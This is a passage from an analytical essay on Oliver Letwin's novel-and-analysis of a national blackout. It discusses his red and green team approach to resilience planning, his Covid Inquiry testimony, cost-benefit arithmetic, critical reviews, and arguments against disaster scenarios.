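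Letwin regards "the riper time", the argument that a danger deserves attention but should be dealt with later, as a speciality of experienced officials. The advice to leave pandemic flu to the Department of Health came close to this, since the exercise that officials had promised did not take place until 2016, after he had left office.

A story about named people can counter some of these habits. It helps most with the invisible benefit of precautions, because readers follow people whom a working fallback might have saved. The date and the duty officer filling in his time sheets make a hypothetical problem feel more real, and the better time to act has still not come by 2037. But a story cannot give ministers more time or protect them if their precautions fail, so Letwin also offers some political advice.

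### The green team and the red team

A minister who talks about fallback options risks headlines that the government expects its defences to fail. On pages 190 and 191, Letwin advises ministers to announce the fallbacks as a second line of protection during a quiet period, which would prevent journalists from later exposing them as a secret plan.

He then divides the work between two teams. The "green" team strengthens the networks. It lacks the resources to defend them against every conceivable attack, so it starts with the attacks it estimates are most likely. The "red" team assumes that the defences have failed and plans how people will manage. Letwin wants it to ignore probability completely and use scenario analysis, which means working through everything that would follow if an event happened. The division makes sense because knowing that a failure was unlikely doesn't help a carer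 once the phones are dead.

For Letwin, serious scenario analysis means tracing the consequences as far as the people who live through them, by "constructing stories like the story told in this book". The team doing the analysis then looks for changes that would give the story a better ending. He warns that it is easy to write down a broad scenario and attach a plan to it instead. He thinks constructing stories will not come naturally to officials used to systems and statistics, and that few people outside the military have the habit. Clark, Newcastle University's reviewer, says Letwin also wants leaders with "emotional intelligence", meaning enough sympathy with people's difficulties to ask the experts the right questions. Good stories might give leaders some practice at sympathising in this way.

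The red team also has to work by trial and error. People find the faults in everyday systems by using them, but nobody regularly uses a fallback, so its faults stay hidden until somebody tests it.

By 2023 Letwin was using "red team" in another sense. In his witness statement it means a group that challenges official assumptions about which risks are serious. He told the Inquiry that 20 or 30 people with relevant expertise would be enough. They would report to the prime minister and a resilience minister, and their careers would not depend on the officials they challenged.

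In a passage Clark quotes from the book, Letwin explains why they would need this protection. Some outsiders whom governments bring in to "think the unthinkable" do so, and the experts dismiss them as eccentric. Others censor themselves to keep the experts' respect.

Keith read from the book at the hearing, but he stated Letwin's argument too broadly. He said that "the system" should concentrate on worst cases without worrying about how likely they are. In the book, only the red team should do this, and the green team still needs statistics. Letwin did not correct him. The difference matters because a government that ignored probability altogether would struggle to decide which defences to build.

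### Is the arithmetic to blame?

Letwin told the Inquiry that treasuries and economists are "fixated with discount rates and probabilities". A discount rate is the percentage by which economists reduce a future cost for each year until it occurs. He complains that a low probability and a high discount rate together make a distant disaster seem not worth worrying about.

A calculation with illustrative figures suggests that the formula is less to blame than he thinks. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a network collapse will cost Britain £200 billion in 20 years' time. The expected loss is 5% of £200 billion, or £10 billion. Discounting it at 3.5% a year for 20 years roughly halves it, to about £5 billion. The government could then justify spending up to £5 billion now to prevent the whole loss, or up to £500 million to prevent a tenth of it.

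Many of the fallbacks missing from Letwin's story ought to be much cheaper than that. If radios, printed lists and rehearsals cost £100 million and prevented a tenth of the loss, they would be worth buying as long as the chance of a collapse was above 1%. Officials could reject them only by setting the probability very low or leaving out much of the damage. Discounting weakens the case for preparing more when the disaster is further off. If it were a century away, the £10 billion would shrink to about £320 million.

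The same method also exposes a weakness in Letwin's approach. A red team that ignored probability could rank fallbacks by how much each would help in a blackout, but it could not tell the Treasury how many of them to fund. Ofcom's rough estimate for an hour of back-up power across the mobile networks was £0.9 billion to £1.8 billion. In this example, the back-up would have to prevent 18% to 36% of the loss to justify its cost. One hour of power would hardly do that in a five-day blackout, although it would also help in shorter, more common power cuts.

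Letwin came close to accepting this at the hearing. He said he should have asked about deadly diseases other than flu, and whether Britain could prepare for them "for a tiny amount of money", which means weighing the cost against the risk.

### Choosing among worst cases

A planner can always make a worst case worse by adding a colder week or a second storm. To deal with this, Letwin groups emergencies by their effects instead of their causes. He told the Inquiry that this gives between five and ten major kinds of whole-system emergency. He also argued that the most important preparations are cheap. Protective equipment and a plan for expanding testing, for instance, would have cost "minuscule amounts" compared with annual health spending of £150 billion.

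This makes the list manageable, but the red team must still decide how severe each emergency should be. A national blackout might last one day or several weeks, and a plan that works for one could be useless for the other. A red team that chooses five days is judging what is realistic, so it still relies on probability.

The Inquiry's findings on the pandemic show how much this choice matters. According to a summary by NHS Providers (2024), which represents health service organisations, the Inquiry found that officials had relied too heavily on one scenario, pandemic flu, and had planned to deal with the effects of the disease instead of preventing its spread. Keith had suggested at the hearing that worst-case planning could have contributed to this. Officials had a figure of 820,000 deaths to prepare for, and may not have asked whether they could stop an outbreak before it became that bad.

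The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *About this module* recommends replacing single "reasonable worst-case" scenarios with a wider range. A passage from the Inquiry's second report, reprinted in East Devon Watch's *Covid Inquiry* (2025), adds that planners should consider the short and long term together.

Letwin could accept much of this, since he presents his story as one of many, and in the paperback preface he warns against assuming that the next crisis will resemble the last. But the book tells the story of only one disaster, and a government that prepared for that one alone would repeat the mistake it made with flu.

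Letwin proposes making up for the lack of practice with at least two large exercises in each Parliament, covering different kinds of whole-system emergency. He also proposes an independent National Resilience Institute with about 35 staff and a budget of £4 million a year. It would advise Parliament and the government but would not run the emergency response.

The Inquiry's chair, Lady Hallett, reached similar conclusions in the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) statement, calling for a UK-wide pandemic exercise at least every three years and an independent statutory body for preparedness. Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry calls for 'fundamental reform' to civil emergency planning* reports that the Inquiry also called for red teams from outside government to ask "what if" questions. These teams would examine official evidence and advice, a role closer to the one Letwin described in 2023 than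 to the one in his book.

### A deliberately undramatic disaster

Letwin left out much of what readers expect from a disaster novel. He told Byrne that a massive cyber-attack would have been a "sexier" cause and that riots were "the lurid end" of the subject. He can imagine the whole world's systems failing, but he confined the collapse to one country because he did not want people to dismiss his example as extreme. Elsewhere in the book, according to Clark, Letwin imagines a long diplomatic effort that builds support for a United Nations convention on protecting networks.

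Letwin put frail elderly people at the centre of the story because everyone knows that many old people need help at home, and a network failure can endanger them without violence or a villain.

Letwin's restraint has limits. He set the blackout on a holiday weekend during a cold spell, with many thousands of deaths, and the book has "Apocalypse" in its title. The publisher, Atlantic Books, was less restrained, promising a book that "reads like a thriller", in which law and order would collapse along with the grid. Readers who bought it for that were likely to be disappointed.

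Hugo Rifkind disliked the book. His review in The Times, quoted in Duncan (2020), *Former Tory minister warns of risk from cyberattack by ‘some autistic person’*, called it a "bizarrely mundane facsimile" of apocalyptic fiction. Letwin had aimed for something "humdrum", so Rifkind was partly objecting to what Letwin had set out to do. When a BBC interviewer raised the review, Letwin replied that the book was not meant to be a great novel: "It may well be terrible, I don't care." In the same interview he listed "some autistic person" among the people who might attack the networks. Duncan's headline quotes that remark, which a disability campaigner condemned as bigoted and ignorant.

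Letwin should have cared more about the quality of the fiction, because readers who do not believe in the characters are less likely to care what would have saved them. Williams thought Letwin was "unlikely to win awards" for the story and found the long technical passages in the other chapters self-indulgent.

Other reviewers thought the combination worked. In Glam Adelaide's *Book Review*, Rebecca Wu writes that the disaster seems implausible at first, but that the mixture of facts and personal stories makes it realistic. She read the book as a mystery, with alternating chapters that draw the reader into working out what has happened. Shiels, who had just lived through the Iberian blackout, called the book "very perceptive". But these people chose to read or review it, so their opinions don't show whether it would persuade the ministers Letwin most needed to reach, who had no time to read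 it.

### The case against disaster stories

*No, the world is not heading for a tech-fuelled apocalypse* (2020), a column published by the Russian state broadcaster RT, objects to planning around imagined catastrophes. The columnist accuses Letwin of contradicting himself by calling the story "pure fiction" and then saying that something like it will happen. The columnist argues that people come to treat worst cases as inevitable, when they would do better to take more risks, innovate and build deeper networks. The main example is the reaction to the coronavirus, which the column calls worse than the virus. The column appeared on 11 March 2020, and the pandemic went on to kill millions of people.

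The charge of contradiction has some force, because a detailed story is always less likely than the general kind of event it illustrates. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 15% chance of a great solar storm by 2037, a 10% chance that such a storm would bring down the whole grid, and a 25% chance of cold weather at the time. The chance of all three is less than four in a thousand. A vivid account can make the combination seem more likely than it is, a mistake psychologists call the conjunction fallacy. Letwin's defence is that other causes could bring down the grid, so the chance of some national blackout is higher than the chance of this one. Readers who take the story as a forecast of a solar disaster will misjudge the risk.

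The columnist's other example is the millennium bug, a fault that engineers feared would make computers misread the year 2000. According to the column, the world spent $300 billion on the problem, and the visible damage was a few failed card machines in Britain and 150 slot machines in Delaware. Letwin's idea of an invisible benefit offers another explanation, that there were few failures because the repairs worked. But there would also have been few failures if the repairs had been unnecessary, so his doctrine cannot prove that the money was well spent. To find out, someone would have to compare organisations that made the repairs with similar ones that did not. *2000s* (2015), published in The World Today, the magazine of the think tank Chatham House, suggests a visible benefit: the scare "may have felt like a con but it refocused IT in Britain".

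The psychologist Steven Pinker argues more carefully against doomsday scenarios in general. He says that fear of hypothetical disasters can itself cause harm, and gives the example of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which its supporters justified by the possibility that Saddam Hussein was developing nuclear weapons. Letwin's scenario largely avoids this danger because the Sun causes the disaster, which gives no country a reason to attack another. Pinker's second argument is harder to answer. He says that people have a limited supply of money, brainpower and anxiety, so each new scenario leaves less for the others. Cheap fallbacks that work in several kinds of emergency use less of that supply, but they still take somebody's time, which Letwin found scarce in government.

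Even a convincing scenario may not lead to action. Britain's 2016 flu exercise lasted three days, and its participants had to work through the crisis instead of reading about it. Williams reports that Sally Davies, then the chief medical officer, said the exercise showed that the country "could not cope with the excess bodies" and was short of ventilators. The government did not act for more than three years, until a real pandemic had begun. Letwin told the Inquiry that someone outside the usual chain of command should check whether ministers act on the lessons of each exercise, and that ministers should have to report regularly to Parliament.

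The form of the book also helps Letwin avoid Williams's question of whether the governments he served in made the networks more fragile. In the story the Sun starts the disaster, and in the analysis the five doctrines apply to governments everywhere, so no minister has to answer for a particular decision. Letwin was more direct about his own part at the Inquiry, where he said that his officials' advice on pandemic flu was "absolutely not an excuse for a minister".
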